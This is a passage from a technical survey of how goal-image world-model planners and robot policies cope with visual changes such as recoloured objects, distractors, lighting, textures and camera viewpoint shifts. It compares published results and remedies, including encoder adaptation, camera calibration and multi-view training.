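Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWorldModel has learned particular colour contrasts between foreground and background instead of the geometry of the task. They attribute its tolerance of green to the green landmark in the training images. Both are hypotheses, and they are not fully consistent. A green canvas removes much of the landmark's contrast with the background and changes the colour behind the block and pusher. If the model relied on fixed contrasts, green should do harm too. A simpler account is that the encoder handles colours it has already seen over large areas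 and gives unreliable outputs for others. This would also explain why recolouring the landmark does so much harm, while letting it fade into a green canvas apparently does not.

Retraining the model with an orange landmark would test whether familiarity matters. If it does, the model should tolerate orange canvases instead of green ones. The test also needs to separate the effect of familiarity from that of the size of the colour change. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) describes a suitable design for LeWorldModel's prediction error on Push-T. It recolours the block either in the pusher's blue or in an unfamiliar orange that changes the rendered image by the same amount, and does the same for the pusher with the block's grey and an unfamiliar purple. Running such pairs through the planner would show whether an unfamiliar colour does more harm than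 a familiar one, or whether it is worse for the block to look like the pusher.

### Distractor squares

Maes and colleagues also used the occlusion wrapper to place increasing numbers of squares over the Push-T image. All the models tested coped with a few squares, but their success fell increasingly fast as more were added, which the paper describes as a quadratic decay.

The shape of this decline is informative, because simple concealment would produce a different one. Suppose that each square has an independent probability $q$ of hiding something the planner needs, and that the model otherwise succeeds with probability $p_0$. With $n$ squares, the success rate is

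$$p(n) = p_0\,(1-q)^n .$$

This curve drops most with the first square and then flattens, whereas the measured curve starts flat and then steepens. The squares must therefore do harm in combination. It may take several to hide the block, since one usually leaves part of it visible. Alternatively, a few squares may shift the latent state only slightly, while many move it into a region where the predictor has never been trained.

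Even when *CF-JEPA* (2026) trained LeWorldModel on images with two distractors, the model's success rate fell below 10% on both Push-T and Reacher. The paper's explanation is that nothing in the training objective keeps irrelevant visual signals out of the latent state. This agrees with the dot experiments of Sobal and colleagues, in which JEPAs kept a fixed background and lost the dot.

The comparison with the occlusion squares is loose, because the distractors in the two studies may look and move differently. But the images in *CF-JEPA* contained enough information for the task, since a modified model trained on the same images solved 87% of Push-T problems with two distractors and 57% with 64. The modified model's latent state separates controllable from uncontrollable features.

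### Other tests on Push-T

*Sandwich-Residuals* (Soni, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested a JEPA that, unlike LeWorldModel and PLDM, has a small convolutional encoder and receives the pusher's state as numbers in addition to the image. The paper is about adapting a model during operation, but it also reports results without adaptation. The agent replanned after every five steps, up to 20 times, and each success rate comes from 250 episodes. Goals were 25 steps from the start, on recordings held out from training. Every change to the picture applied equally to the live image and the goal image.

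| Change to both images | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Brightness reduced by a tenth | 65.6% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise on 1% of pixels | 55.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 50.4% |
| Red pusher | 50.0% |
| Red landmark | 29.6% |
| Red block | 14.0% |

Slightly darkening the image did not measurably reduce performance, while noise and blur reduced it moderately. Recolouring the irrelevant landmark halved the success rate, which supports the finding in *stable-worldmodel* that planners can depend on an object with no role in the task.

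The goal image also showed the red block, so a mismatch between the two images cannot explain the fall to 14%. Nor can a constant encoding error, which would have cancelled out as in the wallpaper example. So either the encoding error varies as the block moves, perhaps because the encoder hardly registers a red block, or the predictor mishandles the unfamiliar latent states. Frequent replanning did not solve the problem.

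In Soni and colleagues' tests, changing the block's colour did far more damage than changing the pusher's, whereas in *stable-worldmodel* it was the least damaging of the four colour changes for LeWorldModel and PLDM. The numerical input probably explains part of the difference, because a model that receives the pusher's position can plan without recognising the pusher. The particular colour may also matter, since Soni and colleagues used only red.

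*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test that the two editions lack. It used the stable-worldmodel library to compare LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and an *object-centric* model, which represents a scene as a few vectors called slots, ideally one for each object. An attention mechanism extracts the slots from the features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. All three models planned with the CEM settings that Maes and colleagues used. A random policy solved 2% of ordinary Push-T problems. The object-centric model solved 84.7%, so the goals were evidently much more familiar than those from random-policy recordings.

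When the pusher, block or landmark changed colour, LeWorldModel's success rate collapsed. DINO-WM's declined only moderately, and the object-centric model's remained the highest. All three models did worse with a new canvas colour, LeWorldModel most of all. These results confirm that a colour change alone can make LeWorldModel fail on familiar goals. They contradict the impression from the February edition that recolouring one object is enough to ruin DINO-WM's plans. Visual changes do still affect DINO-WM, and Toso and colleagues also found that it did worse on PointMaze with new backgrounds.

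Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute the advantage of DINO-WM and the object-centric model mainly to their frozen, pretrained features. This is plausible, because DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images of blocks, discs and backgrounds in many colours. But both models also represent each image with many vectors, each tied to a place or an object, whereas LeWorldModel compresses the scene into one. A red block mainly disturbs the vectors for the block, so the rest can still guide the planner. A red canvas disturbs nearly all of them, which would explain why DINO-WM did worse with it. Separating the two explanations would require testing a model with pretrained features and a single vector, or one with a grid of features learned from Push-T alone.

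### Lighting and texture in three dimensions

Push-T has no lamps or shaded surfaces, so these tests don't show how goal-image planners respond to changes in lighting. The usual three-dimensional test is a task from the OGBench suite in which a simulated robot arm must move a cube to within 4 cm of its position in the goal image. Soni and colleagues trained DINO-WM on this task, then reduced the light intensity from 0.7 to 0.3. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 58.7% (94 to 88 of 150 episodes), a difference that chance could easily produce.

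This looks like robustness, but the task is a poor instrument for detecting a loss. Success depends only on where the cube ends up, and in many recordings the cube barely moves in 25 steps. According to Nazirjonov and colleagues, a random policy succeeds 48% of the time. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports each score both as it stands and as a share of the possible improvement over doing nothing. LeWorldModel with CEM, for instance, has a plain score of 74.0% and a corrected score of 40.9%. From such a pair one can recover the success rate $f$ of an agent that does nothing:

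$$\frac{74.0 - f}{100 - f} = 0.409, \qquad f \approx 56\%.$$

If an idle arm succeeded at the same rate in the lighting test, DINO-WM did only about 7 points better than an idle arm in normal light and 3 points better in dim light. A drop of about 7 points in its success rate could therefore mean that it had lost all its planning skill.

Nazirjonov and colleagues could detect a decline somewhat more easily, because their object-centric model scored 72.7% on the ordinary cube task. They dimmed and brightened the light and changed the colours of the cube, arm and floor. The object-centric model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal scores. LeWorldModel coped fairly well with new cube and arm colours, unlike on Push-T, where its score collapsed. A new floor colour, however, lowered its score almost to that of the random policy. Changing the background again lowered scores more than changing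 the objects. The test may overstate the tolerance of new object colours, because its lenient success criterion hides some failures and one of the new cube colours, red, is close to the original crimson.

The results of texture tests also vary by task. *PhyLatent* (2026) added background and texture patterns across the whole picture, in both the live image and the goal image. Planning transferred well on the cube task but failed clearly on Reacher and on TwoRooms, a navigation task, even though the method's training included simpler changes of appearance. As in the red-block test, matching the goal image to the live image did not prevent failure. Good performance on the cube task is therefore weak evidence that a planner will tolerate new textures on other tasks.

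## Camera changes

When the camera moves, almost everything in the picture shifts, some objects disappear behind others, and the same motor command produces a different movement in the image. A new canvas colour changes pixel values but leaves every object in place. In the *ROBOSNAP* tests on a real robot, a new camera viewpoint did much more harm than a dark room or a tablecloth.

### From motor commands to image motion

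Let $X$ be the position of a point in the robot's coordinates, which have their origin at its base. The camera's orientation, a rotation matrix $Q$, and its position, which enters through a vector $q$, convert $X$ into the camera's coordinates. The lens then projects the result onto the picture:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X_c \\ Y_c \\ Z_c \end{pmatrix} = QX + q, \qquad u = u_0 + F\,\frac{X_c}{Z_c}, \qquad w = w_0 + F\,\frac{Y_c}{Z_c}.$$

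Here $(u, w)$ is the pixel where the point appears, $(u_0, w_0)$ is the centre of the picture, and $F$ is the focal length in pixels. The camera's *extrinsics* are $Q$ and $q$, and its *intrinsics* are $F$, $u_0$ and $w_0$. Changes in lighting or texture don't affect any of these parameters.

Dividing by the depth $Z_c$ produces parallax, which the frame-shift wrapper cannot reproduce. With $F = 500$, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts an object 0.5 m away by 100 pixels and an object 2 m away by 25 pixels. Moving the camera can also hide a cup behind the arm, so that the image no longer shows where the cup is.

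According to *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026), moving the camera changes the future image but not the correct action, provided the action is expressed in the robot's base coordinates. A policy that outputs only actions could therefore learn to ignore the viewpoint, as it could ignore a colour. But a planner that compares predicted images, or their encodings, with a goal image has to predict the effect of the viewpoint correctly.

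A world model can go wrong when an overhead camera is rotated. Suppose the camera looks straight down at a table. During training, a command along the robot's x-axis moves its hand right in the picture, and a command along its y-axis moves it up. If someone then rotates the camera 90 degrees anticlockwise, the x-command moves the hand down in the picture and the y-command moves it right.

Suppose also that a goal image taken after the turn shows the goal 1 unit to the right of the hand, and that the encoder reads both positions in the picture perfectly. The predictor still associates movement to the right with the x-command, so the planner chooses that command. The hand moves down, and its distance from the goal grows from 1 to 1.41. After the next plan the distance is 2. More generally, if the camera turns by an angle $\theta$ and the robot executes a fraction $f$ of each plan before replanning,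 each cycle multiplies the distance by

$$\sqrt{1 - 2f\cos\theta + f^2}.$$

When the camera is rotated by 30 degrees, each plan the robot executes in full cuts the hand's distance to the goal by about half, so the hand still gets there after replanning. At 60 degrees, the hand circles the goal without getting closer. With shorter steps between replans, the hand can reach the goal at any angle below 90 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, it moves away from the goal however often the robot replans.

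The plan would still work if the encoder converted picture positions into robot coordinates, but the encoder would first have to infer the camera's orientation from the picture. This is impossible on a bare table, because a picture of one arrangement taken after the camera is turned is identical to a picture of another arrangement taken before. The encoder needs a fixed reference in view, such as the robot's base or, in Push-T, the green landmark.

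### V-JEPA 2-AC and the robot's axes

V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for robot arms, has to cope with changes in real cameras. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained its predictor, which has about 300 million parameters, on top of a frozen video encoder. They used less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of Franka arms under human control. Each action specifies a change in the hand's grip and in its position and orientation relative to the robot's base. The robot uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to plan towards a goal image, and replans after every action.

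The model receives no information about the camera's position, so it has to infer the direction of the robot's axes from a single colour image. Assran and colleagues point out that the robot's base is often outside the frame, which leaves the axes undetermined and leads to errors in the model's predictions.

They measured these errors by moving the camera around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees, where 0 degrees is at the robot's base and 90 degrees is to its left. At each position the arm made a series of random horizontal movements, recorded as a 201-step trajectory. For each pair of successive frames, they used the later frame as the goal and found the action that the model rated best for reaching it. A perfect model would return the action that the arm had really taken. They put the 200 inferred actions in a matrix $A$ and the real ones in $B$, fitted the two-by-two matrix

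$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \lVert AW - B \rVert_2,$$

and extracted the rotation closest to $W^\star$. The angle of that rotation is the error in the inferred axes.

The error varied almost linearly with the camera's angle, possibly because the model defaults to a typical camera position and only partly adjusts for the actual one. Even if it always used the middle of the range of angles, its axes would be off by only 25 degrees at either end, and by the formula above, each complete step would remove more than half the remaining distance. This would fit the reaching tests, in which the arm always came within 4 cm of the goal but took less direct steps than it could have.

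The error includes uneven stretching as well as rotation. $W^\star$ had a condition number of about 1.5, so it stretches one direction about 50% more than another. The mean absolute error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. If that error remained after the fit, correcting the axes would still leave a substantial error in each movement.

Assran and colleagues suggest using the same procedure as a calibration. The robot would make some random movements, compute $W^\star$, and then rotate every planned action accordingly. In the overhead example, this would fully correct the commands. In their own experiments, instead of calibrating, they tried different camera positions by hand and left the camera in the best one for all tasks.

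With the camera well placed in that position, the model succeeded in every reaching trial and placed a cup correctly in 16 of 20 trials across two laboratories. The sweep measured the inferred axes, not task success, so it does not show how many grasps would fail from a worse position. The choice of position may also have favoured V-JEPA 2-AC over the other systems, if the researchers based it on how well V-JEPA 2-AC performed.

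Later work has continued to keep the camera in one place. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used a fixed camera that viewed the robot from the left. A fixed camera suits a robot bolted to a bench, but *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) lists several cases where this setup fails: people bump into cameras, mount them on other platforms or hold them by hand, and a camera on a mobile base drifts as the base moves.

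### Adapting the encoder

Yang, Ze and Xu (2023), in *MoVie*, took the opposite approach and let the agent adapt to a new view while operating. They used TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, which plans for predicted reward and has no goal image. For tasks with a dexterous hand they used MoDem, a variant of TD-MPC that makes efficient use of demonstrations. They trained each agent with one fixed camera and then tested it under four changes:

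- a *novel view*, with the camera in a different fixed position;
- a *moving view*, with the camera travelling back and forth along a set path;
- a *shaking view*, with random noise added to the camera's position at every step;
- a *novel field of view*, which makes everything in the picture larger or smaller.

The agent receives no rewards during the test, so it learns from its own prediction error. In the notation used so far, MoVie minimises

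$$\lVert P(E'(o_t), a_t) - E'(o_{t+1}) \rVert,$$

where $E'$ is a modified encoder and the predictor $P$ stays frozen. After a quarter turn of the overhead camera, for example, the frozen predictor expects the x-command to move the hand to the right, but the picture shows it moving down. The encoder can remove the discrepancy by turning the picture back. If the predictor were free to learn as well, it could adopt the new directions instead, and the latent states would no longer match those on which the agent learned its rewards, values and policy.

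To make such corrections easy, Yang and colleagues insert two *spatial transformers* into the encoder, one before each of its first two convolutional layers. A spatial transformer is a small network that predicts six numbers from its input and uses them to shift, rotate, scale or shear that input. The rest of the encoder also adapts, but with a learning rate a hundred times lower. The agent stores its 256 most recent observations and makes 32 updates at every time step.

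The tests, all in simulation, covered 11 movement and balancing tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (scored up to 1,000), four tasks with an xArm robot arm and three with the Adroit hand. Each result is an average over three random seeds with 20 episodes each, and the agent adapts during those same episodes. The table gives the average scores without and with MoVie.

| Camera change | Control Suite | xArm | Adroit |
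|---|---|---|---|
| Novel view | 396 → 623 | 16% → 46% | 8% → 34% |
| Moving view | 606 → 674 | 20% → 42% | 15% → 45% |
| Shaking view | 442 → 558 | 42% → 45% | 30% → 63% |
| Novel field of view | 527 → 771 | 34% → 75% | 31% → 68% |
| All four | 493 → 656 | 28% → 52% | 21% → 53% |

The results behind these averages differed greatly between tasks. From a novel view, the success rate for reaching with the xArm rose from 3% to 95%, but the rate for putting a peg in a box rose only from 5% to 6%. The Adroit hand went from never opening a door to opening it in 66% of episodes. In a running task with a two-legged walker, adaptation lowered the score from 127 to 94. Some results also varied widely between seeds. With a shaking camera, for example, the score for spinning an object with a finger was 284, with a standard deviation of 474.

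Larger camera moves were harder to correct. In cheetah-run, another running task, the unadapted agent scored 266, 90 and 49 at three increasing levels of difficulty, and MoVie raised these scores to 467, 342 and 215. MoVie gained least on the xArm when the camera shook. The prediction error is probably a poor guide there, because the necessary correction changes with every frame and the difference between two frames mixes the camera's movement with the arm's.

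Further tests support both parts of the design. Average success in hammering with the xArm across the four camera changes was 32% with the predictor frozen and 6% when it was also allowed to learn. Leaving out the spatial transformers reduced average success from 52% to 40% on the xArm tasks and from 53% to 30% on the Adroit tasks. Keeping the transformers but replacing the prediction loss with one based on inferring the action from successive images reduced success even more, to 32% and 21%.

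Yang and colleagues report that MoVie's relative improvements over an agent that does not adapt were 33%, 86% and 152% in the three groups of tasks. These figures don't measure how much of its original performance the adapted agent recovered, and the Adroit hand still failed nearly half the time after the 152% improvement. Geometry also limits the method, because a transformation defined by six numbers can rotate or stretch a flat picture but cannot move near and far objects by different amounts or reveal something hidden.

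### Telling the model where the camera is

If the camera's position is known, it can be an input to the model. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, describes the position coarsely, with one of seven labels (left, right, wrist, front, back, head or top), and learns a separate adjustment for each. Its models have up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. They can take one view or several, in any order.

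The label does not give the camera's angle, so the model still has to infer it from the image. Every position in the V-JEPA 2-AC sweep, for example, would count as "left". Zholus and colleagues placed their external camera to the left of the arm for the real-robot tests and added a second camera on the wrist. The largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and completed a pick-and-place task in 27% from a single goal image. A wrist camera should help if the external one moves, because the hand's position and orientation determine where the wrist camera is.

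A more exact method gives the model the line of sight through each pixel. If the camera is at $c$ and the line through a pixel points in direction $d$, six numbers describe that line, known as its Plücker coordinates:

$$(d,\; c \times d).$$

When the overhead camera turns, the line through a pixel at the right edge leans towards the robot's y-axis instead of its x-axis. The line's coordinates therefore give the network the camera's orientation, even above a bare table. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that three kinds of robot policy coped much better with new viewpoints when given these coordinates. Without them, the policies often inferred the camera's position from the static background, which failed when the workspace or the camera shifted. The paper exposed this shortcut with six simulated tasks, each built in one version with a fixed scene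 and another with a randomised scene. A test that moves the camera but keeps the same background could miss the shortcut.

Another option is to draw the action in the image. *World Action Planner* (2026) computes the joint positions that a candidate action would produce and renders the arm as a skeleton from the camera's viewpoint. The world model then receives the intended movement in image coordinates and only has to predict how the surroundings respond. When the camera turns, the skeleton turns with the scene, which avoids the mismatch that made the overhead plan fail. *WoVR+* (2026), which uses a world model to train policies, combines such drawings with a map of each camera's rays, on the grounds that the projected position of the hand does not fully describe the geometry when the head and wrist cameras are in different places and move differently.

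The clearest figures for new viewpoints come from vision-language-action models, which do not plan with a world model. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) compared a policy designed for configurable cameras with π0.5, giving both four camera views. On the simulated RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, unseen camera positions lowered the success rate by 16.00 percentage points for π0.5 and by 0.81 points for VersaCamVLA. On LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, VersaCamVLA's success rate fell from 95.70% to 95.15%. These results suggest that a suitable design can nearly eliminate the drop in success rate caused by a moderate viewpoint change, but they don't show that a planner searching through predicted images would benefit equally.

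Methods that use the camera's exact position need a way to obtain it. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) recovers it from an ordinary recording of the moving robot, without printed calibration patterns. The method renders the robot from its recorded joint positions and adjusts the camera's three position and three orientation values until the rendering matches the video. The same calibration works for every recording from that camera until someone moves it. CamVLA, the policy in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, instead estimates the position from the current image. This avoids a separate calibration, but the image must contain enough clues to the camera's position.

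### Training on many views

Training a world model on recordings from many cameras, which seems the simplest remedy, can make it worse if it has no information about the viewpoint. Suppose half the training pictures of the bare table come from one overhead camera and half from another turned by 180 degrees. The same picture and command then lead to movement to the right in half the cases and to the left in the other half. A predictor trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, a hand that does not move, which is useless for planning.

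Something similar may have happened with V-JEPA 2-AC. Assran and colleagues found that training on both the left and right Droid cameras, without identifying the camera position, gave worse results than training on the left cameras alone. RoboJEPA was trained on labelled views from both sides, but it also differs in its data, encoder and size, so its results don't show how much the labels helped. Without labels, a model could also work out which way the camera is facing from a single past command and the movement that followed.

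Training on varied viewpoints has had only modest success by itself. Yang and colleagues cite success rates of only about 10% to 20% from unseen views after training on RoboNet, a large collection of robot videos from many viewpoints. Newer models use several views of the same moment to learn the geometry of the scene. *Structured 4D Latent Predictive Model for Robot Planning* (2026) compares three-dimensional world models trained with 4, 10 and 40 camera views, all of which used four views during operation. More training views improved planning success and the consistency of the predicted geometry.

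*ViewDreamer* (Mao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a video world model for cameras that vary in number, position and order. The model generates each view with a pretrained single-view model, and the views exchange information only through shared vectors, which group matching regions across the pictures. The number of views increases gradually during training. Mao and colleagues report better generalisation to unfamiliar cameras and scenes, both for a world model that takes actions as input and for a world-action model.

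### Planning without image coordinates

A planner can also avoid image coordinates. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) added a simulated laser scanner to the stable-worldmodel platform and adapted three JEPA designs to the scanner's output, including one based on LeWorldModel. The planner constructs the encoded goal from the current latent state and a target 3D position and orientation, so it needs no goal image. These models could match their image-based counterparts. The points must still be in the robot's coordinates, and converting them requires the scanner's position.

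*Representation-Guided Generation and Integration of Executable Programs for Robot Manipulation* (2026) plans with the recovered positions of objects instead of a learned latent state. Its programs take the camera as a parameter, so they worked with two different views without code changes. Performance still depended on what the camera could see, because hidden objects made the recovered positions less reliable.

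### Choosing a remedy

If a system relies on a fixed camera and the camera moves, someone has to put it back. A model that takes the camera's position as input needs a new calibration. If the model adapts to the new view instead, the agent needs time to move and observe the results. A model trained on many views may need no changes, as long as it can infer the viewpoint from the current image or recent history.

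Calibration and adaptation both use known robot movements and the images that followed, but they differ in how much they try to learn from them. Assran and colleagues' proposed correction has one unknown angle, a full calibration of the camera's position and orientation has six unknowns, and MoVie adjusts the whole encoder. With fewer unknowns, the robot needs fewer movements and is less likely to learn a false correction, but it can correct only the errors that those unknowns describe. For a robot arm with a camera on a stand, it makes sense to fasten the camera in place, check the inferred axes with a few random movements, and recalibrate if those axes have rotated. Adapting the encoder is more attractive when nobody can model the change in advance. None of these studies compares the remedies on the same goal-image planner, so the choice between them rests more on geometry than on measured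 success rates.

If the goal image was taken before the camera moved, rotating the planned actions makes the hand travel in the intended direction, but towards the goal's old place in the picture. Taking a new photograph solves this if someone can set up the desired scene again. If the encoder has been adapted with MoVie's method, the planner could instead encode the old photograph with the original encoder and live images with the adapted one, because the adaptation is meant to map the new view to the old latent states. A goal given as a position in the robot's coordinates remains valid wherever the camera is.

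## Lighting and texture in robot manipulation with generative models

LeWorldModel trains on images from a single environment, whereas large video generators learn from web footage of many different scenes, so a robot that uses one might cope better with visual changes. World-action models, most of which build on such generators, have had mixed results in tests. The best of them cope well with new lighting, but so do good robot policies without video pretraining. New textures are harder for them, and pretrained image features seem to help more with textures than video pretraining does.

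### How a world-action model produces an action

The starting point is usually a network that turns random noise into video. An autoencoder compresses the frames, and the network generates the compressed version. To make a robot policy, developers extend the network so that it also generates an *action chunk*, a short sequence of motor commands. A common training method, *flow matching*, mixes the true future video and actions $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions:

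$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau x .$$

The network receives this mixture with the current image and the instruction, and learns to output $x - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the true chunk. To control a robot, the network starts from pure noise and moves it in the predicted direction over several *denoising steps*. The robot then executes the resulting chunk, takes new images and repeats the process.

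Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, describe the difference from a vision-language-action model (VLA) in terms of probabilities. A VLA learns $p(a_t \mid s_t)$, the distribution of actions given the present state. A world-action model learns one of two things:

$$p(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{or} \quad p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\; p(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

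Cosmos-Policy builds on NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos-Predict2 and generates the future and the actions together. LingBot-VA builds on the generator Wan2.2 and predicts the future first, then infers the actions that would lead to it.

A world-action model normally generates one future, roughly what a demonstrator would do next, and the actions that go with it, whereas a goal-image planner compares the outcomes of many candidate actions. The world-action model's success rate therefore depends on both prediction and policy. An experimenter can bypass an explicit planner's predictor to see whether it caused a failure, but a world-action model has no list of candidates to check. If it fails on a new tablecloth, it may have predicted the wrong future or derived the wrong actions from the right one. It may also succeed despite a bad prediction if its actions hardly depend on the predicted image.

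### Two benchmarks with seven perturbations

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus, by Senyu Fei and colleagues, alters the 40 tasks of LIBERO, in which a single Franka arm works with one external camera and one on its wrist. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which Zhang and colleagues made themselves, does much the same for 50 tasks with two arms and three cameras. Both benchmarks have seven types of perturbation:

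- *camera*: a new position or orientation of the external camera;
- *robot*: a different starting pose;
- *language*: a reworded instruction;
- *light*: changes in brightness, colour and shadows;
- *background*: new textures on the table and its surroundings;
- *noise*: blur, fog and similar image faults;
- *layout*: additional objects, and shifts in the position of the objects the task involves.

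Only the light, background and noise changes affect appearance alone. The lighting changes on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus can be severe. The simulator multiplies the red, green and blue values of its lamps by random factors between 0 and 3.5. In some episodes it also moves the main light far to one side, switches shadows on or off, or makes surfaces shinier. Each RoboTwin 2.0-Plus score comes from 50 episodes on each of 50 tasks, so sampling error is only about two percentage points.

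The table shows LIBERO-Plus success rates for seven of the models. GE-Act and Cosmos-Policy are world-action models. VLA-JEPA is a hybrid, a VLA that also learns to predict future states from human video. The other four are VLAs.

| Perturbation | Cosmos-Policy | GE-Act | VLA-JEPA | π0.5 | ABot-M0 | X-VLA | π0, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 94.4% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 91.3% |
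| Camera | 75.8% | 60.7% | 64.2% | 75.4% | 60.4% | 23.4% | 61.0% |
| Robot | 63.3% | 77.0% | 67.7% | 77.5% | 67.9% | 89.7% | 40.8% |
| Language | 81.7% | 77.4% | 88.1% | 85.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 63.5% |
| Light | 96.5% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 96.9% | 96.2% | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| Background | 88.9% | 86.0% | 93.4% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| Noise | 92.7% | 90.9% | 65.8% | 89.7% | 86.4% | 62.7% | 80.1% |
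| Layout | 82.2% | 80.2% | 83.9% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
| Total | 82.2% | 80.3% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 71.4% | 69.4% |

World-action models score high on this benchmark under changes in noise, lighting and layout, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they are strongly robust to all three. However, they clearly lead only under noise. π0.5 has the highest total and the best scores for light and layout. Averaged over light, background and noise, π0.5 scores 93.7%, Cosmos-Policy 92.7%, ABot-M0 91.4% and GE-Act 90.9%. The world-action models are relatively weak on background textures, where seven of the ten VLAs and hybrids in the full comparison did better than both of them.

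Such rankings can depend a lot on the implementation. Fei and colleagues had reported a total of 53.6% and a camera score of 13.8% for π0. When Zhang and colleagues reran it with a different implementation, they measured 69.4% and 61.0%. The 16-point difference in the total is larger than the gap between GE-Act and most of the VLAs, and several of the other scores also come from earlier papers.

The world-action model did much better on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus. MOTUS, another hybrid, uses the same video generator as LingBot-VA but produces its actions through a separate vision-language model.

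| Perturbation | LingBot-VA | MOTUS | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 87.0% | 78.4% | 65.6% |
| Camera | 28.9% | 21.6% | 45.6% | 23.2% |
| Robot | 36.2% | 85.0% | 27.6% | 65.2% |
| Language | 87.3% | 83.2% | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Light | 89.0% | 84.6% | 49.6% | 63.1% |
| Background | 91.3% | 84.4% | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| Noise | 80.9% | 43.1% | 64.9% | 49.7% |
| Layout | 87.9% | 82.8% | 56.8% | 34.8% |
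| Total | 74.2% | 71.5% | 58.6% | 53.1% |

The totals match the average of all eight scores above them, including the unperturbed score. Including that score favours models that are better to begin with. Over the seven perturbations alone, LingBot-VA averages 71.6%, MOTUS 69.2%, π0.5 55.8% and X-VLA 51.3%.

LingBot-VA led in five categories, but it also had the best score without perturbation. Under new lighting it retained 97% of that score, while X-VLA, which has no video pretraining, retained 96% of its own and π0.5 only 63%. Background changes had almost no effect on LingBot-VA but reduced the two VLAs' success by about a tenth of its unperturbed level. LingBot-VA coped worst with camera changes. Moving the camera up to 15% closer and turning it by at most five degrees about each axis cut its success by 63 points.

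π0.5 lost nothing under new lighting on LIBERO-Plus, so its poor result here needs an explanation. The lighting changes may be harsher. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves, whereas they used the developers' released versions of the other three models, so a less successful fine-tuning run could have contributed.

### Does video pretraining explain the results?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness of world-action models at least partly to what the video generator learned before it was trained to control robots. Their best example is Cosmos-Policy, a video generator fine-tuned on demonstrations of the tasks without general robot training first. It still scores 13 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than π0, which was trained on over 10,000 hours of robot data. π0.5 scores higher than both, but its training combined recordings from many robots and homes with images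 and text from the web.

The other world-action models are weaker evidence because their robustness may come from robot data. Before fine-tuning, GE-Act trained on about 3,000 hours of robot recordings and LingBot-VA on about 16,000. Model size probably doesn't explain the LIBERO-Plus results, since Cosmos-Policy and GE-Act have only about two billion parameters each, though LingBot-VA has 5.3 billion.

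The RoboTwin training set also includes some of the variation that the benchmark tests. For each task it has 50 ordinary demonstrations and 500 from randomised scenes with different textures and clutter. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies only on ordinary RoboTwin scenes and tested them on randomised ones. The score for π0.5 fell from 69.1% to 46.4%, and the score for a policy built on a vision-language model without robot pretraining fell from 52.3% to 12.7%. Adding future prediction to the second policy changed its score on randomised scenes by at most about two points. High scores for background and layout on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus may therefore depend largely on varied demonstrations.

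The models also differ in speed. To produce a chunk of actions, π0.5 takes 63 milliseconds, GE-Act takes 300 and Cosmos-Policy takes 390. LingBot-VA takes 5.2 seconds in its RoboTwin configuration, which uses 25 denoising steps for the video and 50 for the actions. Its configuration for real robots uses three steps for the video and five for the actions, and takes 480 milliseconds, but the robustness scores are for the slower RoboTwin configuration.

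Experiments that hold most of these differences fixed provide better evidence. The next table combines two of them, both on LIBERO-Plus. The first three rows are from Ma and colleagues. Their basic policy adds an action generator to a vision-language model, and their improved version also has a separate module that predicts future DINOv3 image features. Fast-WAM, which they included for reference, builds on Wan2.2 but does not predict future video when it runs. The last two rows are from *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026), which added DINOv3 features, as an additional input and prediction target, to a Wan2.2-based world-action model that does generate the future.

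| Model | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language policy, actions only | 48.2% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 65.3% | 71.8% |
| The same with future prediction | 59.7% | 97.6% | 95.9% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Fast-WAM | 18.8% | 83.2% | 45.7% | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Wan2.2 world-action model | 51.2% | 94.3% | 62.0% | 66.6% | 74.7% |
| The same with DINOv3 features | 64.2% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 86.0% | 84.0% |

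A policy with no video pretraining handled new backgrounds far better than either Wan2.2 model without DINOv3. Adding features from DINOv3, an image encoder, recovered 22 of the points the larger world-action model had lost. This fits the results of Nazirjonov and colleagues, whose planners with frozen image features tolerated new object colours much better than LeWorldModel did. Most of the benefit came from learning to predict the features. Prediction alone raised the total to 81.9%, while supplying only the current image's features raised it to 76.5%.

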